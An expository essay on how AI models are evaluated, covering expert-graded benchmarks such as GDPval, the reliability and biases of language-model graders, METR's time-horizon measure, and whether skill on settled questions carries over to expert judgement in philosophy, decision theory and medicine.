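Graders see a report's layout before they check its figures, and checking takes effort. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's win rate as 48% for PowerPoint files and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. This is consistent with Claude winning comparisons because of appearance. But the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so file type may not explain the difference.

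A change to GPT-5's instructions gives more direct evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its documents to images and check them for errors before submitting. This removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 points. The instructions also covered accuracy, so layout may not account for the whole gain. A client could reasonably object to black squares in a report, but the danger is that a tired grader might prefer a neat spreadsheet with a wrong total to a plain one with the right total.

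One solution is to score the parts separately. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis checks facts and instructions against a rubric and judges the quality of the analysis and presentation by pairwise comparison. The two methods can rank models differently. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating than Claude Fable 5.2 (1,800 against 1,785) but a lower rubric score (61.2% against 66.1%). A company preparing a sales pitch and one preparing a tax return might reasonably choose different models.

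### One professional for a whole profession

Both benchmarks compare the model with one person's work on each task, and that person is not typical. OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Those it accepted also had the advantage of writing the requests that their own work would answer. EuroExec's authors had the same advantage when evaluators ranked their answers first. Freelancers who sell a sample of past work will presumably choose something they are proud of.

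A model that narrowly loses to the professionals in GDPval could still beat a typical colleague of theirs. Suppose the professionals are rated 100 points above the colleague, which under the rating formula means the colleague would beat them 36% of the time. A model that beats the professionals 48% of the time is only 14 points below them and therefore 86 points above the colleague, so it would win 62% of comparisons with the colleague's work.

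Researchers could measure how a typical professional would score by having a second professional do each task and comparing the two human versions blind. If the second professional won or tied only 40% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be better than a typical professional's rate. Without that figure, a win rate measures only how a model compares with selected experts on tasks they designed.

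### Rare disasters

A win-or-tie rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one as the same loss. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, meaning that using the work would have caused serious harm. The examples in their instructions include insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, this comes to nearly 2 tasks in 100.

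A business could avoid most of these by having an expert check the work, but checking uses up much of the time saved. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average. Reading and assessing its work took an expert 109 minutes. If the expert redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version is worse than a professional's, the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

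The business then gets the work done only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and the same checking time, the total time would fall to about 175 minutes, and the work would get done 2.3 times as fast.

Skipping the check saves far more money until something goes wrong. A professional's time on one of these tasks costs about $361. If 1.8% of the model's work is catastrophic and nobody notices, the savings disappear once the average failure costs more than about $20,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, but a bad golf club booking guide probably wouldn't. Professionals make serious mistakes too, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not have anyone rate the human work that lost the comparison, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 made them more often.

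## Can a language model grade expert judgement?

Testing one model on GDPval can take about 2,000 hours of professionals' time. Many benchmarks instead use a language model to grade the answers, which is faster and cheaper. On some judgement questions, these graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But this agreement alone doesn't establish good judgement, because a grader can reach it and still have serious faults.

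### Cost, prompts and repeatability

Expert grading gets expensive quickly. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to compare research reports written by AI systems. An expert needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, so each ranking cost about $25, and a benchmark's developers have to pay again for every new model.

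An automatic grader works from a written prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave graders a news article and two summaries labelled A and B, and asked which summary was better and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 3. Other prompts ask for a score or supply a rubric. It often helps to add a few examples that people have already marked. When Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added four examples, nearly all their graders improved. Asking graders to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

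Graders are fairly but not perfectly repeatable. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had GPT-4.1 label 90 items, then ran the same prompt twice more at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The labels matched 96.7% and 93.3% of the time. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning had a larger effect, lowering kappa between the old and new labels to 0.68. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the same definitions, lowered it to 0.57.

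A model grading against an answer key only has to recognise the correct answer in whatever form it takes. When there is no key, as when it compares two business plans, it has to decide which answer is better, and researchers can check its decision only against people's opinions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, say that human judgement defines the correct label in such cases. That seems right for a question such as "is this reply comforting?" but is less convincing for "which treatment is safer?", where later evidence could show that all the human judges were wrong.

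### Order, length and self-preference

Zarei and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers affects the verdict. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four graders compared the summaries in pairs. Each grader saw every pair in both orders. When graders had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the grader and the prompt layout. The summary printed next to the article usually had the advantage.

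These summaries were very similar, which probably made the effect larger. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one candidate was clearly the stronger model. It won overall in all ten reruns, whichever answer came first, although some verdicts on single items changed between reruns.

Verdicts that flip are also less accurate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. When a verdict flips, the grader is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy across both orders is exactly 50%. Benchmark designers can run both orders and count a flip as a tie. Zarei and colleagues also let graders answer "equal" and had them assess the summaries on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement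 between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

Length also affects which summary wins. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

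Graders also tend to favour their own answers. On a set of medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked it. This is better evidence of bias than a high win rate, because a grader's own answer may really be the best. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text of the answers. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias.

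Models may favour their own outputs because they favour familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing graders' own outputs with equally familiar outputs from other models. For the most familiar outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench.

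A grader can also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends checking how often the grader makes the same mistake with an equally capable model's answers. If it wrongly prefers its own bad answers 40% of the time and the other model's bad answers 35% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 5 percentage points. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference, but only one of their graders had also written summaries. The simplest precaution is to use a grader unrelated to the models under test.

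### Why matching the experts proves little

Researchers often accept an automatic grader once it agrees with experts as closely as the experts agree with each other. GDPval's grader came close to this standard and EuroExec's passed it. But simulations by Richie and colleagues showed that the standard is easy to meet when the experts are inconsistent.

In EuroExec, two evaluators' scores on the five-part rubric had a correlation of 0.29. Suppose each score is the sum of the work's quality, which both evaluators perceive in the same way, and random noise, which is independent for each evaluator. If we scale the scores to have a variance of 1, quality has a variance of 0.29 and noise has a variance of 0.71. A noise-free grader would report the quality itself. Its correlation with either evaluator is the variance they share divided by the product of their standard deviations:

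0.29 / (√0.29 × 1) = √0.29 ≈ 0.54

A grader with a correlation of 0.40 would therefore beat the human figure of 0.29 and still be well short of what is possible. The average score of five experts would also beat the human figure, with an expected correlation of 0.44 to a sixth expert's scores, only because averaging cancels some of the noise.

The experts may also share a bias. Suppose the correlation of 0.29 between them is made up of 0.15 from sound content and 0.14 from attractive layout, and the two are unrelated. A grader that measured only layout would have a correlation of √0.14, or about 0.37, with each expert, which is higher than the experts' 0.29 with each other.

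### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a more careful way to decide whether a grader can replace a person. It works like this:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and the grader rates them too.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they check whether that person or the grader agrees better with the remaining people.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
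4. They subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share because human ratings cost more. A statistical test then shows whether the grader's share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. They repeat this for each person and correct for having run several tests.
6. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The allowance for experts is generous. Suppose that on 100 items the grader does better than an expert on 20, worse on 25 and equally well on 55. The grader's share is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.80, a difference of 0.05. The standard deviation of the item-by-item differences is about 0.67, so the test statistic is:

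*t* = (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.67 / √100) ≈ −2.2

A value below about −1.7 is significant at the 5% level, so the grader counts as beating the expert. If it gets the same result against two other experts, it passes the test even though it did slightly worse than all three. A pass means the grader is not much worse than an expert and costs less, which may be good enough for ranking models but not for advising a patient.

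Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of ratings, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. Success depended on the exact question. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models did well at judging colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

They also prove that the ideal grader under this test always gives the panel's majority answer or, on a numerical scale, its average rating. The test therefore measures how closely a grader matches the panel, including any mistakes its members share.

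In many studies each person rates only some of the items, so the original test can't be used. For these studies, Omar and colleagues developed a version that repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the grader's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by up to a tenth, so if people's agreement is 0.50 on a scale like kappa's, the mixed group's has to stay above 0.45.

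With a standard prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of grader and dataset (35.3%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47.3%), although trying several prompts also gives a grader more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little shared opinion for a grader to preserve.

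### When more than one rating is reasonable

Both tests assume that each rating shows what a person thinks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single person may find two ratings reasonable but have to pick one. This can happen when a comment lacks context, or when the instructions don't define a word such as "toxic".

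For example, suppose 30 of 100 online comments could fairly be called either toxic or harmless, and human raters who have to choose call all 30 harmless. One grader also accepts both labels as reasonable for these comments but picks "toxic" when forced to choose, so it matches the raters on only 70% of the comments. Another grader accepts only "harmless" for the 30 and matches the raters on all 100. A website that wants to remove anything with a reasonable toxic reading would be much better off with the first grader, but the second gets the higher score on the usual measure of agreement.

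Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a grader by its agreement with forced choices, where each rater had to pick a single rating, could give a result up to 31% worse than choosing it by its agreement with all the ratings each rater found reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper with eight models, Mistral Small was the best grader of toxicity but ranked second from last when the study used forced choices.

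The size of this effect is uncertain because the existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other ratings people would have accepted. They varied their assumptions to see how the results changed. A benchmark can easily reduce the problem by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and explaining when to use it, or by asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. If a large set of forced choices already exists, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items provides most of the benefit.

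### Astronomy: models that agree with each other

Mao's study shows that checking one automatic grader against another can be misleading. Several systems generated astronomy research questions from older papers. Raters then read abstracts of later papers and decided whether scientists had answered each question, made progress on it, asked it without resolving it, or ignored it. Five models, a professional team of human annotators, and a non-expert who had worked on one of the systems all labelled the same 90 questions.

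| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Professional team and non-expert | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Every model agreed with the professional team at least as well as the non-expert did, so all five would pass the usual standard. But a kappa of 0.26 is poor, and Mao concludes that the four categories are too vague for anyone to apply reliably. The study had only one professional team, so we can't tell from it how well two astronomers would agree.

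Someone who checked Claude Fable 5 only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have found a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the human figure. We can't tell from this agreement whether the two models applied the definitions more consistently than people did or learned similar habits from similar training data.

In another check, which needs no human labels, Mao gave GPT-4.1 the later papers that belonged to a different question. The share of questions it marked as having received scientific attention fell from 74% to 20%. The grader was clearly using the evidence, but it still gave credit on one question in five from the wrong papers.

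Comparisons between the systems held up better than the labels themselves. Mao used three OpenAI models as graders to test four conclusions about which system did better. The grader's scores supported the conclusion in 9 of the 12 cases, and both systems scored zero in the other three. A bias shared by all three graders could still have affected every result.

### Research reports: better at ranking systems than reports

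Hwang and colleagues studied a benchmark in which AI systems search the scientific literature and write long reports on computer science. Its automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores how well a report covers the necessary points, how much of it is relevant and how well its citations support its claims.

The experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair and could call a tie. They gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time, and the grader matched an expert 51.6% of the time. By the usual standard, which compares these two rates, the grader is nearly as good as an expert, but neither rate is high. When the two experts agreed, the grader matched their verdict only 62.4% of the time, so disagreement between experts doesn't explain all of the grader's disagreements with them.

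The grader agreed with the experts more closely on the six systems' average scores (a correlation of 0.40) than on individual reports (0.25). We would expect this if many errors on individual reports cancel out in the averages, although six systems are too few for a precise estimate. Much of the disagreement about systems came from one of them, Elicit, and without it the correlation rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had changed the format of Elicit's reports, which may have lowered the experts' opinion of them.

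Experts agreed with the grader on overall preference less often when judging questions they had written about their own research (57.3% of 75 pairs) than when judging questions near their field (65.0% of 60 pairs). The researchers conclude that the grader resembles a general researcher more than a deep specialist. That is plausible, but with so few pairs, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

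Changing the grader made little difference. Across six runs with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overall agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%. Matching the experts is difficult partly because they valued different things, which no single score can reflect. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on whether the citations supported the claims.

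### Empathy: a grader close to the experts

Automatic grading worked much better in a study of supportive conversations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 detailed questions about the conversations, such as whether the helper gave practical advice.

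Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements on a rating scale less than large ones. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers.

The comparison slightly favours the model. The 0.58 is the agreement between one expert and another, while the 0.60 is the agreement between the model and the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than a single expert's ratings. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation and the median behaves like an average, a fourth expert as good as the other three would score about 0.68 against the panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore close to an expert but probably not better than one.

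Its performance also varied a lot between questions.

| Question about the helper | Median agreement between experts | Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Did they encourage the other person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Did they give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Did they dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Experts and the model both did well when the answer depended on something visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. The model did badly at spotting dismissive replies, a weakness that can't be seen in the overall median of 0.60 but is serious in a grader meant to protect people from harmful conversations.

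The people who had asked for support also answered six of the questions about their own conversations. Their ratings differed from those of both other groups, with a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd workers and only 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the support-seekers and the crowd workers may have rated replies too generously. Even so, a service that wants people to feel understood should ask its users, because a grader that matches the experts perfectly could still fail to measure what users value.

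### What people still have to check

An automatic grader is easiest to justify when experts agree fairly well, the grader comes close to them on each important criterion, and researchers only want to compare systems over many items. The empathy study fits much of this description, apart from questions such as the one about dismissing emotions. The astronomy labels don't fit it, because the human raters barely agreed. Even a good grader shouldn't be the final check on one patient's treatment plan, because its errors can't average out over a single case.

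Screening can find some faults before any expert is involved. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened graders for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. They looked for missing scores, compared the graders with each other and tested whether any grader favoured its own model family. This exposed answers that had been cut off partway through. They warn that graders can agree and still be wrong, and propose a final stage, not yet carried out, in which experts mark the answers without seeing the graders' scores.

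For work like GDPval's, that stage would take 300 hours if three experts each graded 100 comparisons at an hour apiece, compared with about 2,000 hours for every model that people grade in full. Researchers would need to repeat this stage as models improve. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement falls when systems are close in quality, so a grader that could tell good reports from bad ones in 2025 may not be able to tell good ones from excellent ones.

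Experts could also test a grader by planting errors. An accountant could change one total in a sound financial report and ask the grader which version is better. The original is clearly better, so the result doesn't depend on how well experts agree. A grader that often picks the altered version isn't ready to grade financial reports.

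## Does skill on settled questions carry over to judgement?

Language models now outscore individual specialists on many settled questions, so it would be useful to know whether the same models also give better advice on questions that divide experts. We can't find out by comparing a high score on GPQA Diamond with a low score on a business benchmark, because the two tests also differ in subject, difficulty and human baseline. Some studies in AI research, philosophy and medicine give better evidence because each covers both kinds of question in one field.

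The models that do best on settled questions may also do best on judgement questions, while doing much worse on them than on settled ones. Similarly, the pupils with the best marks in maths may also write the best essays, even if every pupil is better at maths than at essays.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures skill on settled tasks by how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people two hours. Models usually work several times faster than people, so the horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

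METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. The model then attempts each task six times, and software checks the results. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. We can write such a curve as:

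*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

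In METR's first data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

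### The pace is more certain than the level

Having people do long tasks is expensive, so METR often has to estimate how long people would take. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January version. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the November version are also estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed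 attempts, which the standard method ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

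None of these corrections shows how well a model does work that software can't mark. METR offers some evidence on this in its account of the method, noting that AI agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it.

The drop is bigger on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. As Faisal reports the results, the 80% time horizon on this work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data for the same models were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

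Uncertainty about human times can't explain a gap that large. But everyday work differs from METR's tasks in several ways, and judgement is only one of them. For example, an employee's request may depend on last week's meeting or on a file the model has never seen. The comparison shows that time horizons don't transfer to ordinary work, but it doesn't show that poor judgement is the reason.

### Two tasks that software couldn't mark

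METR also tested judgement directly in its November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and in a separate task they scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did.

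Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is competent work and a useful design has to be better than that. For example, a sound evaluation doesn't help METR if it repeats one METR already has.

How bad it is for a model to produce no useful designs depends on how often METR's staff would use a colleague's design. If they would use one in 20, a model as good as their colleagues would have a 36% chance of producing nothing useful in 20 attempts. If they would use half, the chance would be about one in a million. METR could measure how often its staff would use a colleague's design by having them judge some of its own researchers' designs mixed in with the models', with the names removed.

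The two parts of the update also set different standards for the models. On the settled tasks, METR compares models with contractors who are new to the project, while the evaluation designs had to satisfy people who work on evaluations every day. A contractor who had never worked at METR might produce no useful designs either. The argument-scoring task is better evidence of a gap in judgement, because the models did worse than people on the same task.

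The update has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to estimate a trend. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Rating philosophical arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is a larger test of how well models judge arguments. It contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated each critique on several qualities, including whether it attacks a central part of the text, how well the attack succeeds and whether its claims are correct. A critique can rate highly on one quality and poorly on another. For example, a critic who points out a wrong date in an essay supporting a new tax is correct but does little to weaken the case for the tax.

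The models' scores on this judgement task correlated well with their general capabilities. Letting them reason at length before answering did not usually help, although it helps a great deal in mathematics.

Epoch AI describes a similar score from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a public leaderboard. The score is the correlation between a model's ratings of arguments and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and from their agreement the developers estimate that the highest achievable score is around 85. If the experts' errors are independent, we can correct for their inconsistency by dividing a model's score by this ceiling. A model that scores 60 would then have a correlation of about 0.71 (0.60 / 0.85) with the average rating of a very large panel.

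Producing good arguments is a harder test than rating them. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one copy of a model looks for a counterexample to a definition and another repairs the definition. If a bachelor is defined as "an unmarried man", a critic might object that the pope is unmarried but hardly a bachelor. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, also rejected many but accepted about twice as many as the experts did. A model that relied on its own verdicts would therefore make many repairs in response to objections that experts would dismiss. Further rounds did not make the definitions more accurate, whereas human philosophers do improve their analyses over time.

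### Right answers and attitudes in decision theory

In decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, one scenario can raise both a settled question and a judgement question. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and a clear box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted you would take both.

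Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Its expected values are:

- Closed box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more. What evidential decision theory recommends is a settled question, but how many boxes you should take is a question of judgement on which decision theorists still disagree.

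In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) wrote capability questions, which have settled answers, and attitude questions, which call for judgement. They gave both to models from several companies. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory more. The models also showed consistent attitudes across different types of question, so they weren't picking answers at random.

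Models that did better on the settled questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the open one. The data can't establish that better reasoning leads to this view, because the stronger models may have come from developers who used similar training texts, or may have learned to give answers that sound cooperative. Nobody has an answer key that would show whether the stronger models' attitudes are better.

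Anthropic describes a newer version, DTBench, with 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Oesterheld wrote most of the capability questions, and Cooper, another specialist, checked them all. Only the capability questions count towards the company's overall measure of conceptual reasoning. That seems right, because scoring attitudes would reward a model for agreeing with whoever wrote the test. But a high score then shows only that a model can apply the theories, and the model might still argue poorly about which one to choose.

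### Diagnosis and treatment

A doctor often starts with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and then narrows it down. The question of the final diagnosis usually has a settled answer. Deciding which conditions to include on the list takes more judgement, because a longer list is safer but leads to more tests.

Rao and colleagues (2026), in *JAMA Network Open*, reported that models got more than 90% of final diagnoses right but failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Much of this apparent gap between settled questions and judgement could come from the marking, because a differential diagnosis consists of several answers rather than one.

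Suppose a complete list has five conditions and an answer fails if it omits any of them. A model that names each condition 72% of the time, independently of the others, will fail 81% of the time (1 − 0.72⁵). Doctors would often fail under this rule too. An 80% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about a model's judgement without partial scores and a human baseline.

Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed physicians on both diagnosis and management (deciding what to do for the patient). On difficult published cases, physicians scored the model's list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the true diagnosis. A list that included the right disease but left out two other reasonable possibilities could get full marks, though it would fail under an all-or-nothing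 rule for the whole list.

The study also used shorter cases that physicians had answered in earlier research. Graders marked these against rubrics, which gave points for things such as the supporting evidence and the next steps. The version of the study from December 2024 gives these median scores:

| | Diagnosis cases | Management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 42% |
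| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 74% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnosis and 42% on management. Physicians' scores fell too, by 40 points, so the management rubric was probably much harder to satisfy. GPT-4's drop alone therefore doesn't show that its skill failed to carry over. Compared with physicians using their usual resources, GPT-4 was 18 points ahead on diagnosis and 8 ahead on management. The newer model was 23 points ahead on diagnosis and 52 ahead on management, so its advantage was larger on the questions that needed more judgement.

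That lead may overstate the model's ability. The comparison used only five management cases, and the rubrics may have rewarded coverage, as on HealthBench. The newer o3 scored below senior residents on the script concordance items, which give marks for matching a panel's ratings. Whether models appear better or worse than doctors at clinical judgement therefore depends a lot on whether the test rewards coverage or agreement with a panel.

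### Training on answers that software can check

One explanation for a gap is that developers train models mainly on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning requires a verdict on each of the model's attempts. Software can check a million programs overnight, far more than the number of business plans a company could ask a panel of executives to mark.

The findings of Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fit this explanation. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined: Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best description of all three was one trend for older models and a separate trend, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change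 in its main index to April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

The three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. None of its four measures tested expert judgement, so the study shows that progress on checkable work got faster but can't show whether progress on judgement did too.

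The fourth measure, WeirdML, complicates the explanation because progress on it did not accelerate, even though software can check the results. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in unusual conditions, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for this kind of set-up, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. If that is right, progress depends on which tasks developers train models on, and not simply on whether someone could check the answers. Judgement might then improve quickly if developers found a good way to train for it, perhaps with rubrics written by experts.

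### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Noisy labels can make a good judge look mediocre. Suppose a model picks the better of two proposals with probability *s*, and the expert's label is right with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, the reasoning behind the agreement ceiling gives this relation for the model's score *m*:

2*m* − 1 = (2*s* − 1)(2*p* − 1)

If the labels are right 75% of the time, a model that picks the better proposal 90% of the time scores 70%, and a model that picks it 70% of the time scores 60%. Their accuracy differs by 20 points, but their scores differ by only 10.

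Label noise could explain why judgement benchmarks often fail to separate strong models from weak ones. It doesn't explain why people do better than models on the same items, because noise lowers people's scores too. On TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, labels are right about 87% of the time by the rough estimate given earlier. Correcting for this would raise Claude Fable 5's score from 60% to about 64% and the researchers' from 77% to about 86%, widening the gap from 17 points to 23.

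The correction accounts only for random mistakes. If the researchers share a preference unrelated to quality, part of the gap won't reflect skill.

Noise also fits poorly with METR's result on evaluation design. If half of the models' designs had been useful and the staff had misjudged one design in five at random, they would still have called about half of the designs useful. They called none useful, so they must have been applying a standard, fair or not, that the designs failed to meet.

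### Too little context or effort

A model may also fail because nobody told it what it needed to know. METR's researchers know which evaluations they have tried and which ones took too long to run. The people who wrote EuroExec's checklists knew what was on them. A talented new employee with only a one-page brief would have trouble in both cases.

More effort alone doesn't seem to improve judgement. Reasoning at length didn't usually help models rate arguments, and extra rounds did not improve the definitions in *The Counterexample Game*. On TASTE, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both formats. These results suggest that missing information is a more likely cause of weak judgement than lack of thinking time. For example, a model can't work out which evaluations METR already has by thinking for another hour. But these experiments mostly gave models longer to think about the same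 page. They did not let a model spend a week searching the literature, running small trials and asking colleagues, as a researcher would before choosing a project.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, so researchers would need to change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train models on checkable work | Train a copy of a model on thousands of judgement tasks that experts have marked | The copy does better on new tasks marked by different experts |
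| The labels are noisy | Have ten experts mark each item instead of one | Models' scores rise close to their scores on equally hard settled questions |
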